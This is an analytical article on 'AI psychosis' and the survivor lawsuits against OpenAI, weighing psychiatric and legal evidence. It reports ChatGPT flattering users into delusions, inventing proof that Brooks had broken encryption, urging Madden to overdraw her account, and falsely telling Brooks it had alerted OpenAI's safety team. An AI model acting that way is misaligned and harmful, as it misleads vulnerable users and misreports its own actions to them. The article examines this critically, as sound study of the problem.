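# AI-associated delusions: the psychiatric debate behind the Social Media Victims Law Center's survivor suits

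## The three survivor suits and how "AI psychosis" came to public notice

"AI psychosis" is the popular, non-clinical name for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. The name spread during 2025 as journalists described people who, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, had come to believe that they had overturned physics or that divine beings were speaking to them. "AI-associated delusions" is a more cautious name for the same cases because it does not imply that the chatbot caused them.

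Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can cause delusions in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. It might only trigger them in people already at risk, or feed delusions that have already begun. Since November 2025 the question has also been part of a group of lawsuits in California, three of them brought by people who lived through such delusions and blame ChatGPT for them.

### The filings of 6 November 2025

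The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm founded in 2021, sues technology companies under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products. On 6 November 2025, it and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy organisation led by Meetali Jain, filed seven suits in California state courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). Families brought four of the suits over the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, the survivor suits, the users themselves are suing. Jacob Irwin filed in San Francisco, and Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks each filed in Los Angeles.

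All seven suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in May 2024. The lawyers allege that OpenAI rushed the release and built the model to hold users' attention. They object to several features, including sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of the merits. Madden and Brooks claim defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, according to Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* and its companion page, *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Since February 2026, both suits have been part of a coordinated proceeding with similar cases.

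The survivors' stories, as told in their complaints, are allegations they intend to prove. Many of the details come from chat logs with dates and times, but the survivors' lawyers chose which messages to quote.

### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is on the autism spectrum and, by his lawyers' account, had no psychiatric history. His amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, describes about two years of ordinary ChatGPT use, mostly for code and research. In April 2025 he began sharing speculative ideas about quantum physics and string theory with ChatGPT, and the replies almost always praised them. By 18 May he had told his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, that he had found a way to travel faster than light, which he called ChronoDrive. ChatGPT called it "one of the most robust theoretical FTL [Faster Than Light] systems ever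 proposed".

Irwin sent 467 messages over 18 and 19 May, and 1,460 over 21 and 22 May, or about one every two minutes around the clock. On 24 May, his birthday, he released a white paper on the theory. Two days later his mother took him to an emergency room after what the complaint describes as three days of mania, a period of abnormally high energy and mood with little sleep. He agreed to be admitted to the Mayo Clinic "for mania/psychosis", signed himself out within a day, and tried to open the door of the moving car on the way home.

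A second admission, this time involuntary, lasted from 28 May to 12 June. Staff recorded that he punched walls, talked with people who did not exist and believed the government was trying to kill him and his family. On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". The wording matters to his case because a doctor chose it more than four months before he sued. But the psychiatrist described the chatbot's role only as likely, and the quoted line includes no reasons for that judgement.

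Irwin relapsed on 28 June, believing that he was a computer under the direction of AI, and went back into hospital until 3 July. His last stay was from 25 July to 26 August. The complaint gives his total time in hospital as 63 days, but the stays it dates add up to about 53 nights. It also dates his return to ChatGPT, which greeted him as "you glorious maniac", to 26 July. That is puzzling because his last hospital stay had begun the day before.

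### Allan Brooks

Brooks, 48, had founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes and had never shown signs of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics, and when Brooks remarked that existing methods looked like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". These exchanges led to a theory, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics", that numbers are not static but "emerge" over time.

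ChatGPT then told Brooks that simulations had confirmed the theory and that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. Brooks emailed the National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies to warn them, and ChatGPT helped draft the emails. No one replied, and he grew frightened. ChatGPT told him that no one had answered because the discoveries were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. Over 21 days he spent more than 300 hours in the chats, an average of about 14 hours a day.

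He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." On 19 May he mentioned that his brother suspected mania, and ChatGPT listed reasons why he was not deluded, including that he had asked for peer review. A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, ended the episode by putting the chance that the discoveries were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

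Brooks doubted the theory throughout, and ChatGPT, which he also doubted, kept reassuring him, so his conviction seems to have depended on it. But his belief gave way soon after he got an outside opinion, which fits poorly with the definition of a delusion as a belief that persists against the evidence. In its account of those weeks, the complaint describes delusional thinking and a mental health crisis but mentions no hospital stay or diagnosis. The losses it lists are to his career, reputation, finances and relationships.

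### Hannah Madden

Madden, 32, of North Carolina, worked for a technology company and first used ChatGPT for writing and translation. Her lawyers say that when she began to ask it about spiritual matters, it answered in the voice of divine beings and called her "a starseed, a light being, a cosmic traveler". She had also seen a "squiggle shape" in her eye, which is a common experience. ChatGPT interpreted it as a "third eye opening", according to the news feature *ChatGPT told them they were special*.

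The harm in her case was largely financial. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job, praised her resignation as "divine precision" and advised her to overdraw her bank account. When she worried about the debt, ChatGPT replied, "You're not building debt. You're building alignment." When her family and friends asked the police to check on her, ChatGPT told her she did not have to let the officers in. Her crisis led to an involuntary psychiatric commitment, and she faced bankruptcy and eviction.

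Her beliefs are harder to classify than a claim to have broken encryption, which an expert could test. Psychiatrists do not ordinarily count a belief as a delusion if a person's culture or religious community shares it, and Tech Justice Law says she was already interested in new age religion. She also allegedly came to think that her friends were not real and that she was not human, which is more telling clinically.

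### The diagnoses and the popular name

American psychiatrists work from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, in which the length of an episode helps to separate one condition from another. Three of its definitions matter here:

- **Manic episode:** abnormally elevated or irritable mood with raised energy, for at least a week, or for any length of time if the person needs hospital care. Sleep falls away, and grandiose delusions may accompany the mood.
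- **Brief psychotic disorder:** delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech for at least a day and less than a month, followed by a full return to earlier functioning. A clinician must first rule out a better explanation, such as a mood disorder with psychotic features.
- **Delusional disorder:** one or more delusions for at least a month, without prominent hallucinations or the other marks of schizophrenia. Apart from the delusion and its effects, the person functions more or less normally.

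The manual has no entry for "AI psychosis" or for "AI-related delusional disorder", the label that Brooks's lawyers prefer. They concede in his complaint that "AI psychosis" is a non-clinical term and offer theirs as more accurate. Their term sounds like an established diagnosis, delusional disorder, but neither man's first episode fits the manual's definition of that disorder. Brooks's belief lasted about three weeks, which is too short, and Irwin's hospital records describe hallucinations and mania.

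Irwin's diagnosis is questionable on similar grounds. The Mayo Clinic admitted him for mania as well as psychosis, and if a manic episode explains the psychosis, brief psychotic disorder is the wrong diagnosis. His relapses in June and July would also give a clinician reason to reconsider it. The diagnosis affects the argument over cause because sleepless nights and sending a great many messages are themselves signs of mania.

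His symptoms also went further than those in many reported cases. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes an analysis by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, who found clear signs of delusional belief in the cases they collected but no hallucinations or disordered thought. On that evidence, "psychosis" overstates what happened to many of the people the press applied it to.

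### The press investigations of 2025

Reporters covered these cases before lawyers took them up. In May 2025 Miles Klee of Rolling Stone wrote about people who had watched someone close to them become absorbed in spiritual fantasies with ChatGPT. YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT* combines Klee's interviews with Reddit posts, including one by a woman whose partner of seven years believed that ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". Partners and relatives can describe a change in behaviour well, but they are less reliable on whether an illness had begun earlier, and they were not usually party to the chats.

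In June, the technology news site Futurism helped to spread an early version of the name with *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025). The same month, The New York Times published a feature on several users, among them Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the idea that the world is a simulation. According to Ha's *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT seemed to confirm the idea, told Torres he was "one of the Breakers", and reportedly encouraged him to give up his anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends. Torres did so, and the changes in his medication and ketamine use make it impossible to isolate the effect of the conversation.

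The Wall Street Journal published Julie Jargon's profile of Irwin on 20 July. According to Futurism, Jargon drew on Irwin's messages and a hospital diagnosis of a "severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms". In the article, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, told the newspaper that AI companies had traded off work on sycophancy against releasing new models.

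Sam Schechner, a colleague of Jargon's who had been talking to academics and medical staff, then worked with another colleague, Sam Kessler, to gather ChatGPT conversations that had become publicly searchable online. Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis About Antichrist, Aliens* reports that they found dozens of delusional exchanges among thousands of chats. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the newspaper's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, presents this as proof that the cases are not isolated. The logs show the same pattern of replies with different users, but they cannot show how common such delusions are, because public chats are not a fair sample of all chats and a log alone does not reveal whether the user believed what was on the screen or had been ill before.

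In August Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times published an analysis of Brooks's case, based on his entire conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to about 3,000 pages. According to Futurism, they traced how a question about pi turned into a mission to save the world's computer systems, while Brooks ate less, smoked large amounts of cannabis and stayed up late. The theory had so little behind it that when Brooks misspelt "chronoarithmics" as "chromoarithmics" in his warnings, ChatGPT adopted the new word without comment. By 21 August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) appeared, posts using the phrase "AI psychosis" had been going viral for weeks.

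Irwin and Brooks were therefore already known to the public when they sued. Irwin's complaint cites the Wall Street Journal article. Brooks's complaint quotes the same "Not even remotely crazy" exchange that The New York Times had printed, and it uses figures from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had gone through Brooks's chats himself. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's criticisms of the company in October. The Times article, Adler's analysis and the lawsuit all describe the same conversation, so their agreement confirms that the quotations are genuine but does not provide additional cases.

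The accounts still differ in places. The Wall Street Journal reported that Irwin began asking about faster-than-light travel in March, but according to his complaint, he used ChatGPT only for work and everyday tasks until April. The date matters because the lawyers link his decline to changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April. The newspaper also reported that he went to hospital after acting aggressively towards his sister, an incident missing from the complaint's account of that day.

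After the crises, Irwin's mother and Brooks each asked ChatGPT to explain its behavior, and each got a reply that reads like a confession. Irwin's lawyers attach theirs as an exhibit, and Brooks's lawyers treat his as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his state. These replies deserve particular caution, because a system that agrees with its user will agree with an accusation as readily as with a theory of time travel. Futurism made much the same point about the reply in Irwin's case. The best reason for distrust is in Brooks's complaint. ChatGPT also told him it had referred his case to OpenAI's safety team, which it had no means of doing.

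## The plaintiffs' case: a product design that produced delusions

The survivors' lawyers argue that ChatGPT's design produced their clients' delusions, and they begin with timing. Irwin and Brooks had both used ChatGPT since 2023 without trouble before OpenAI changed the product in April 2025. By the end of May, Irwin was in a psychiatric ward and Brooks had spent three weeks on a discovery that did not exist. Because the men themselves had not changed, the lawyers blame the change in the product.

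### What changed in April 2025

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* for Brooks describes two changes that month. A larger memory let ChatGPT draw on details it had stored from a user's earlier conversations, and an update to GPT-4o made the model, as OpenAI admitted, "noticeably more sycophantic".

OpenAI later attributed the update's sycophancy to a change in its reward signals, the scores used in training to make some kinds of reply more likely than others. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree. The lawyers say OpenAI deliberately put user satisfaction ahead of safety. The company chose to add the signal, but nothing in the statements the lawyers quote suggests that it wanted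 the flattery.

The dates fit the plaintiffs' case less well than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, before Brooks asked about pi and well before the worst of Irwin's crisis. The lawyers answer that the withdrawal did not fix the problem, and the chat logs support them, since most of the praise they quote dates from May. But if GPT-4o flattered its users with or without the update, the update cannot explain why two men came to harm that spring after using ChatGPT safely for so long. The larger memory, which OpenAI kept, and the change in what the men were asking about are better explanations.

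The episode does help the lawyers show what OpenAI knew. In a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. Those concerns are much broader than psychosis, but the post predates most of the messages in either case.

Irwin's earlier use of ChatGPT may also have been more troubled than the argument requires. According to the complaint that Tech Justice Law Project filed for him, a five-year relationship ended shortly before Christmas 2024. One of ChatGPT's saved memories, covering six months, records that he kept inventing "during deep depression" and turned to AI for "mental validation and theory testing". His lawyers quote the entry to show how much ChatGPT had stored about his state of mind, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that he used the product only for work and everyday tasks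 until April. Depression some months before a manic episode can also be a sign of bipolar disorder, which would be another explanation for what followed. However, ChatGPT wrote the entry, so it cannot replace a medical history.

His relapses are a further difficulty. The lawyers say he had been away from ChatGPT for about two months when he returned to it on 26 July, yet he went back into hospital twice in that time. Psychosis can outlast whatever set it off, so ChatGPT may still have started the illness, but the relapses suggest that the illness could continue without it. Brooks is the better example of a delusion that depended on the product, because his belief collapsed once another chatbot contradicted it.

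### Memory, manner and flattery

The lawyers argue that ChatGPT's features reinforced one another, creating what they call an "echo chamber of one". In their account, memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, supplied personal material. A human-like manner, with phrases such as "I understand", made the product seem like a confidant, and sycophancy led it to agree with the user. Each warm reply encouraged the user to disclose more, which gave ChatGPT more to use in the next one.

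For example, Irwin told ChatGPT that a talk with his mother had "grounded" him. It replied that he was in the middle of "a cosmic symphony", called him "the Timelord" and said his mother had looked at him "like you were still 12". This reply turned a conversation that might have steadied him into a reason to trust ChatGPT over her. ChatGPT also helped him plan a "Restoration Protocol" that would make his sick grandfather whole again by 2035–2037, so stopping the work would have seemed like giving up on his grandfather.

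ChatGPT's replies to Brooks's doubts are the most persuasive part of the case. He repeatedly asked for evidence, and ChatGPT invented it. On 13 May, for example, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It said no, and offered as proof that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys" with working code. When he said he was obsessed with the project from waking to sleeping, it described this as obsession "in its purest and most sacred form".

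The same exchanges weaken the claim about warnings in Brooks's case. Irwin's lawyers argue that a warning would have introduced "necessary skepticism". Brooks was already sceptical enough to ask for more than 50 reality checks, so he lacked an honest answer rather than scepticism.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations. ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, they say, so it could have refused to go along with a delusion. But a request for the text of a book is easy to recognise, while a question about time travel might come from a novelist or a physics student. Their argument about long conversations is stronger. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single prompts. Irwin had sent 1,460 messages in two days, and in August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards could become less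 reliable in long exchanges. That statement is good evidence of the weakness, but it came too late to show that OpenAI knew of it in May.

### Steven Adler's test of the Brooks chats

The best measurement in the case comes from Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's chats. He ran a set of OpenAI's own classifiers on one conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The complaint reproduces his chart:

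| What the classifier looked for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Futurism noted that OpenAI had developed the classifiers for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes each classifier as a language model instructed to answer one question about a piece of conversation. One, for example, checks whether the chatbot has just used a pet name such as "honey" and answers yes, no or unsure.

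Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples and expected some mistakes. They meant the classifiers to describe broad patterns, not to describe any single conversation precisely. Even so, mistakes would have to be very common to overturn rates above 80%. Flattery was ChatGPT's normal way of answering in this conversation. It continued when Brooks considered pressing his warnings on the National Security Agency, and ChatGPT told him his instinct was "dead on".

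It is harder to say how unusual this was. Adler's chart notes that the rates varied between conversations, but it has no figures for ordinary users. Phang and colleagues found that some of their classifiers flagged everyday conversations far more often than others did, so a rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, a cheerful chat about a job application might also score highly for constant positivity.

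The rates also don't measure anything about Brooks's mind. A novelist who asked ChatGPT to help with a thriller about broken encryption might get equally flattering replies and remain well. To learn whether the flattery made Brooks ill, one would need to know when his belief took hold, how he was sleeping and what else was happening in his life. In their research on emotional use of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues similarly found it hard to tell whether a model was pushing users towards such use or giving them what they already wanted. Their trial followed 981 people for 28 days and measured outcomes such as loneliness and dependence, but not delusions.

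The test shows that software could have noticed the pattern. In an interview reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler went further and said that OpenAI had not connected this signal to the rest of its safety system. Futurism wrote more cautiously that OpenAI either was not using the classifiers or had not said so. Researchers had built the classifiers to study large numbers of chats, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had a working warning system and chose not to use it.

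### The theory of aberrant salience

The lawyers explain what happened in the users' minds with a theory from schizophrenia research called aberrant salience. The brain chemical dopamine helps to give things salience, which makes them stand out as worth attention. When this process goes wrong, neutral things, such as a number plate or a stranger's cough, seem full of meaning. The person looks for an explanation of this strange feeling, and the explanation becomes a delusion.

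The lawyers propose that ChatGPT amplifies the process, and some of the logs fit that claim. ChatGPT told Irwin that coincidences were "stacking" in his favour, and it gave the squiggle in Madden's eye a spiritual meaning. But in the original theory, the false sense of meaning comes from disturbed dopamine signalling inside the person. A chatbot that calls an idea historic supplies the meaning from outside, and someone might believe it without any dopamine disturbance. To connect chatbot use to the process, researchers would have to measure salience or dopamine in people before and after heavy use.

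None of the nine papers that the complaints cite on aberrant salience appears to be a study of chatbot users. Seven date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the later two, one concerns aberrant salience in psychosis generally and the other emotional abuse and schizophrenia. The complaints also state that disturbed dopamine signalling "is believed to occur" with some chatbot and social media use, but their source for that passage is a 2012 study by Roiser and colleagues of people at risk of psychosis. The lawyers also call the link between chatbots and delusions "under-researched", which is a fairer description.

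### Problems with the citations

Some of the other citations have little to do with the claims they are meant to support. The lawyers say that recent literature links "several key risks and mechanisms" to psychosis-like experiences in chatbot users, but they cite Zhong, Luo and Zhang (2024), a review of how well chatbots relieve depression and anxiety. For the danger of human-like manners, they cite Hasei and colleagues (2025), a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients. The lawyers' memorandum asking for the cases to proceed together, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), cites the same study after a passage claiming that ChatGPT and similar products "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users".

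The reading list on Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) includes an academic article on mania and emotional contagion from chatbots, but its title says only that chatbots "may contribute" to the condition.

The complaints also cite "OpenAI's own research" for the finding that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. OpenAI apparently did not do that research. The wording closely matches the abstract of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The difference matters because the lawyers need to show what OpenAI knew, and outside research is weaker evidence of that. They could have cited a better source, a paper by Phang and colleagues, whose lead author worked at OpenAI.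 Phang and colleagues wrote that a chatbot might exploit sycophancy to win higher ratings from users at the expense of their well-being.

The complaints also misstate a statistic from OpenAI's report of 27 October 2025. They say that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of "mania, psychosis or acute suicidal ideation". OpenAI gave that figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania alone. It reported suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15%, a figure the complaints quote in the next sentence.

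Other errors suggest the lawyers reused text without checking it. Both complaints wrongly define ChatGPT's memory feature as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data. In the paragraph linking the design to Brooks's injuries, the lawyers blame it for the "loss of her job and apartment", which seems to describe Madden's case.

None of this disproves the theory, and the lawyers can still call expert witnesses. But it means their argument depends mostly on the chat logs and reports of individual cases.

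### ChatGPT's confession

Irwin's lawyers treat the self-assessment that ChatGPT wrote for his mother as an admission of "multiple critical failures", but it is unreliable evidence. It dates the start of his mental health crisis to 10–18 June, by which time he had already been in hospital for about two weeks. It refers to internal OpenAI publications, though there is no sign that ChatGPT had read them. It also includes the promise "I will not do it again", which ChatGPT could not guarantee.

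The document would not help Irwin much even if a court accepted it. It describes his crisis as "partially triggered" by ChatGPT, a weaker claim than his lawyers make. It also says he prompted ChatGPT with "fictional powers" during a period of distress, which OpenAI could use to argue that ChatGPT was continuing a fantasy he had started.

Brooks's lawyers are inconsistent about such statements. They rely on ChatGPT's list of his symptoms to show that OpenAI knew of his state, but a few paragraphs later they say that its reports to the company "were made up". Nolan reports that even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims of self-reporting so convincing that he asked the company whether they were true, and it told him they were not.

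Statements from people at OpenAI deserve more weight. A support agent wrote to Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards", although the agent was responding to Brooks's own description of events. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that by August the company was openly calling its chatbot "too agreeable". According to Santa Clara University, Adler has warned that AI companies prefer to publish material that reflects well on them, so an unflattering admission is more credible. But these admissions concern how ChatGPT behaved, not whether it made anyone psychotic.

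### The choice of label

Although the lawyers prefer "AI-related delusional disorder" to "AI psychosis", they still claim in a heading in both complaints that ChatGPT and similar platforms "Cause AI Psychosis in Unsuspecting Users". The paragraph beneath it makes a much weaker claim about cause, describing a risk of "triggering or worsening psychosis-like experiences" in users with biological, psychological or social vulnerabilities.

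The lawyers also stretch their new label beyond delusions. Their memorandum applies it to all eight cases they wanted to bring together, including the deaths of Adam Raine, aged 16, and Amaurie Lacey, aged 17. A person can be suicidal without having delusions, and the memorandum's short summaries of those two cases mention no delusion apart from the label itself. A shared diagnosis would make the cases look more alike, which would support the request to handle them together. Raine's parents, who by then had different lawyers, opposed the request. The court granted it under the plainer title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

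The lawyers shorten the label further on their website. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the condition as "widely referred to as AI delusional disorder", although the complaints give "AI psychosis" as the popular name. Dropping the word "related" makes AI sound like part of the diagnosis, but the plaintiffs have to prove its role.

### Healthy users and vulnerable ones

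The complaints refer to reports of delusions in people with no history of them, and present Irwin and Brooks as two such people. They also say the harm is greatest among people who are prone to psychosis, autistic, isolated or in crisis, and that ChatGPT "preyed upon" each man's vulnerabilities.

These claims can both be true, just as a heatwave can make a healthy adult ill while being far more dangerous to someone with heart disease. A person with no psychiatric history may also have an unnoticed vulnerability. Irwin, who is autistic and had recently been through a painful breakup, belongs to the higher-risk group as his own lawyers define it. Pleading both also makes legal sense, because the lawyers do not yet know what they will learn about their clients from medical records and expert witnesses. If they discover a hidden vulnerability, they can still argue that OpenAI should have designed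 for such users and warned them.

The lawyers could use cases in which ChatGPT worsened an existing illness to show that it endangers vulnerable people. But to show that it can make a healthy person psychotic, they would have to rule out an illness that was already developing.

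## What psychiatrists hold: cause, trigger, amplifier or misleading label

An illness that appears during heavy chatbot use may have begun earlier, so psychiatrists, like the survivors' lawyers, have difficulty establishing whether the chatbot caused it. *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) quotes John Torous, a psychiatrist at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who doubted that a chatbot was likely to induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factor, though he added that people may not know they have one. His caution is sensible, but it makes his view hard to disprove, because a doctor can attribute any unexpected illness to an unnoticed risk.

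The clinicians differ mainly over how much the chatbot contributes, and several of them hold more than one position at once.

### A first episode: Ms. A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical reports of psychosis that began during chatbot use. The patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine, and she took the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She understood how language models work from her studies and her job, but she had never used a chatbot before.

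She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some ordinary questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night giving ChatGPT details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

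Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and disorganised. She spoke rapidly, jumping between ideas, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. On the third, cariprazine, her delusions disappeared, and she went home seven days later. The doctors recorded "unspecified psychosis" and had yet to rule out bipolar disorder.

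Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, when she was short of sleep from air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

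Pierre and colleagues call the psychosis new-onset because she had never had an episode before, but they list several risk factors: her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lost sleep and what she described as a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking". They think her symptoms fit either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep.

The two episodes support different conclusions about the chatbot's role. Pierre and colleagues read the logs from before the first episode and concluded that ChatGPT had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages. The delusions in the second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which they concede fits a role that was "more coincidental than causal". Ms. A was short of sleep and taking both prescription drugs each time. Her early question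 about a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find" also suggests that the belief was forming before ChatGPT had done much to encourage it.

### People already at risk

In an August 2023 editorial, before there were any verified cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could set off psychosis in predisposed people. He argued that it is unsettling to talk to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, and that this could trigger psychosis, especially if the chatbot confirmed the person's far-fetched ideas. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* describes his invented examples, including a user who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who has devised a plan to save the planet. Two years later, Brooks had very similar fears and ambitions.

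Østergaard (2025) returned to the question in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, when users and, more often, their relatives had already been writing to him about such experiences. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", although he called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tested the hypothesis. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure changes in volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to a chatbot. His caution is appropriate, because people who write to a psychiatrist known for this hypothesis are likely to have stories that support it.

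Østergaard grew more confident between the two editorials, but in 2025 he was still asking about people prone to mental illness. The two are consistent, because a trigger is a cause even if it affects only people who are already susceptible.

Ragy Girgis, a professor of clinical psychiatry at Columbia University, says in the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?* that chatbots reinforce unusual ideas but do not create them. He places every belief on a scale of conviction and counts it as a delusion only at 100%. A chatbot might move someone from 20% to 30%, or from 99% to 100%. He considers the move to 100% the worst outcome because he regards psychosis at that point as irreversible. He thinks it is probably more common for a chatbot to persuade someone who already has a psychotic disorder to stop taking medication, though the press reports this less often.

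By Girgis's standard too, Brooks may never have had a full delusion. Girgis's claim about irreversibility is harder to accept. He accepts that medication can control psychosis, but Ms. A's delusions cleared within days, and brief psychotic disorder by definition ends in full recovery. On his scale, a chatbot could also matter a great deal without starting anything, if it supplies the last increase in conviction.

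*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a person can cope with, and people with a genetic predisposition, early trauma or certain habits of thought can cope with less. Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot as a new kind of stress, available at any hour, that keeps users emotionally aroused and disturbs their sleep. They also compare it with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. A therapist uses a patient's trust to gently question a belief, but a chatbot can gain the same trust and confirm the belief.

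They make no causal claim but describe how researchers could test one. If the model is right, more hours of use, particularly at night, should raise the risk of symptoms most in people who were already vulnerable.

### Catalyst and amplifier

In their 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*, Hamilton Morrin, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues asked how everyday AI "might be fuelling psychosis". The Lancet Psychiatry published a later version in 2026. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes the journal version as a synthesis of 20 cases from the media. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a sentient AI and romantic attachment. The cases began with ordinary use, and people gradually moved away from shared reality ("epistemic drift") before acting on their beliefs.

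Augustin and colleagues distinguish amplifiers from catalysts, following a typology by Torous and two colleagues. A chatbot is an amplifier when it worsens symptoms a person already has, and a catalyst when new symptoms emerge in someone previously healthy. Torous's earlier doubts are compatible with the catalyst role, since the person may have had a risk that went unnoticed.

The amplifier and catalyst roles may need different explanations. Augustin and colleagues explain the amplifier role by pointing to habits of thought that researchers have already linked to delusions, such as jumping to conclusions on little evidence. They think conspiracy beliefs and cults are better comparisons than schizophrenia for the catalyst role. That comparison would fit Brooks better than Irwin, who relapsed while he was away from ChatGPT.

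### The proposed loop

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a delusion might develop. Someone begins by using a chatbot for practical tasks, finds it useful and comes to trust it. The conversations turn to personal or philosophical matters, and last longer if the person is lonely or stressed. Because the chatbot seems unlikely to judge, the user confides ideas that a friend might have questioned, and may start to treat it as a being that understands.

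The chatbot agrees with the user's idea and may invent facts to support it. The user grows more certain, spends more time in the chat and less with people who might object, and sleeps less. Tiredness and isolation make it harder to check the belief against reality, so the next agreeable reply is more convincing. Augustin and colleagues cite early evidence that chatbots agree more readily when users state a belief with certainty and in the first person. If so, the user's growing certainty would itself make the chatbot more likely to agree.

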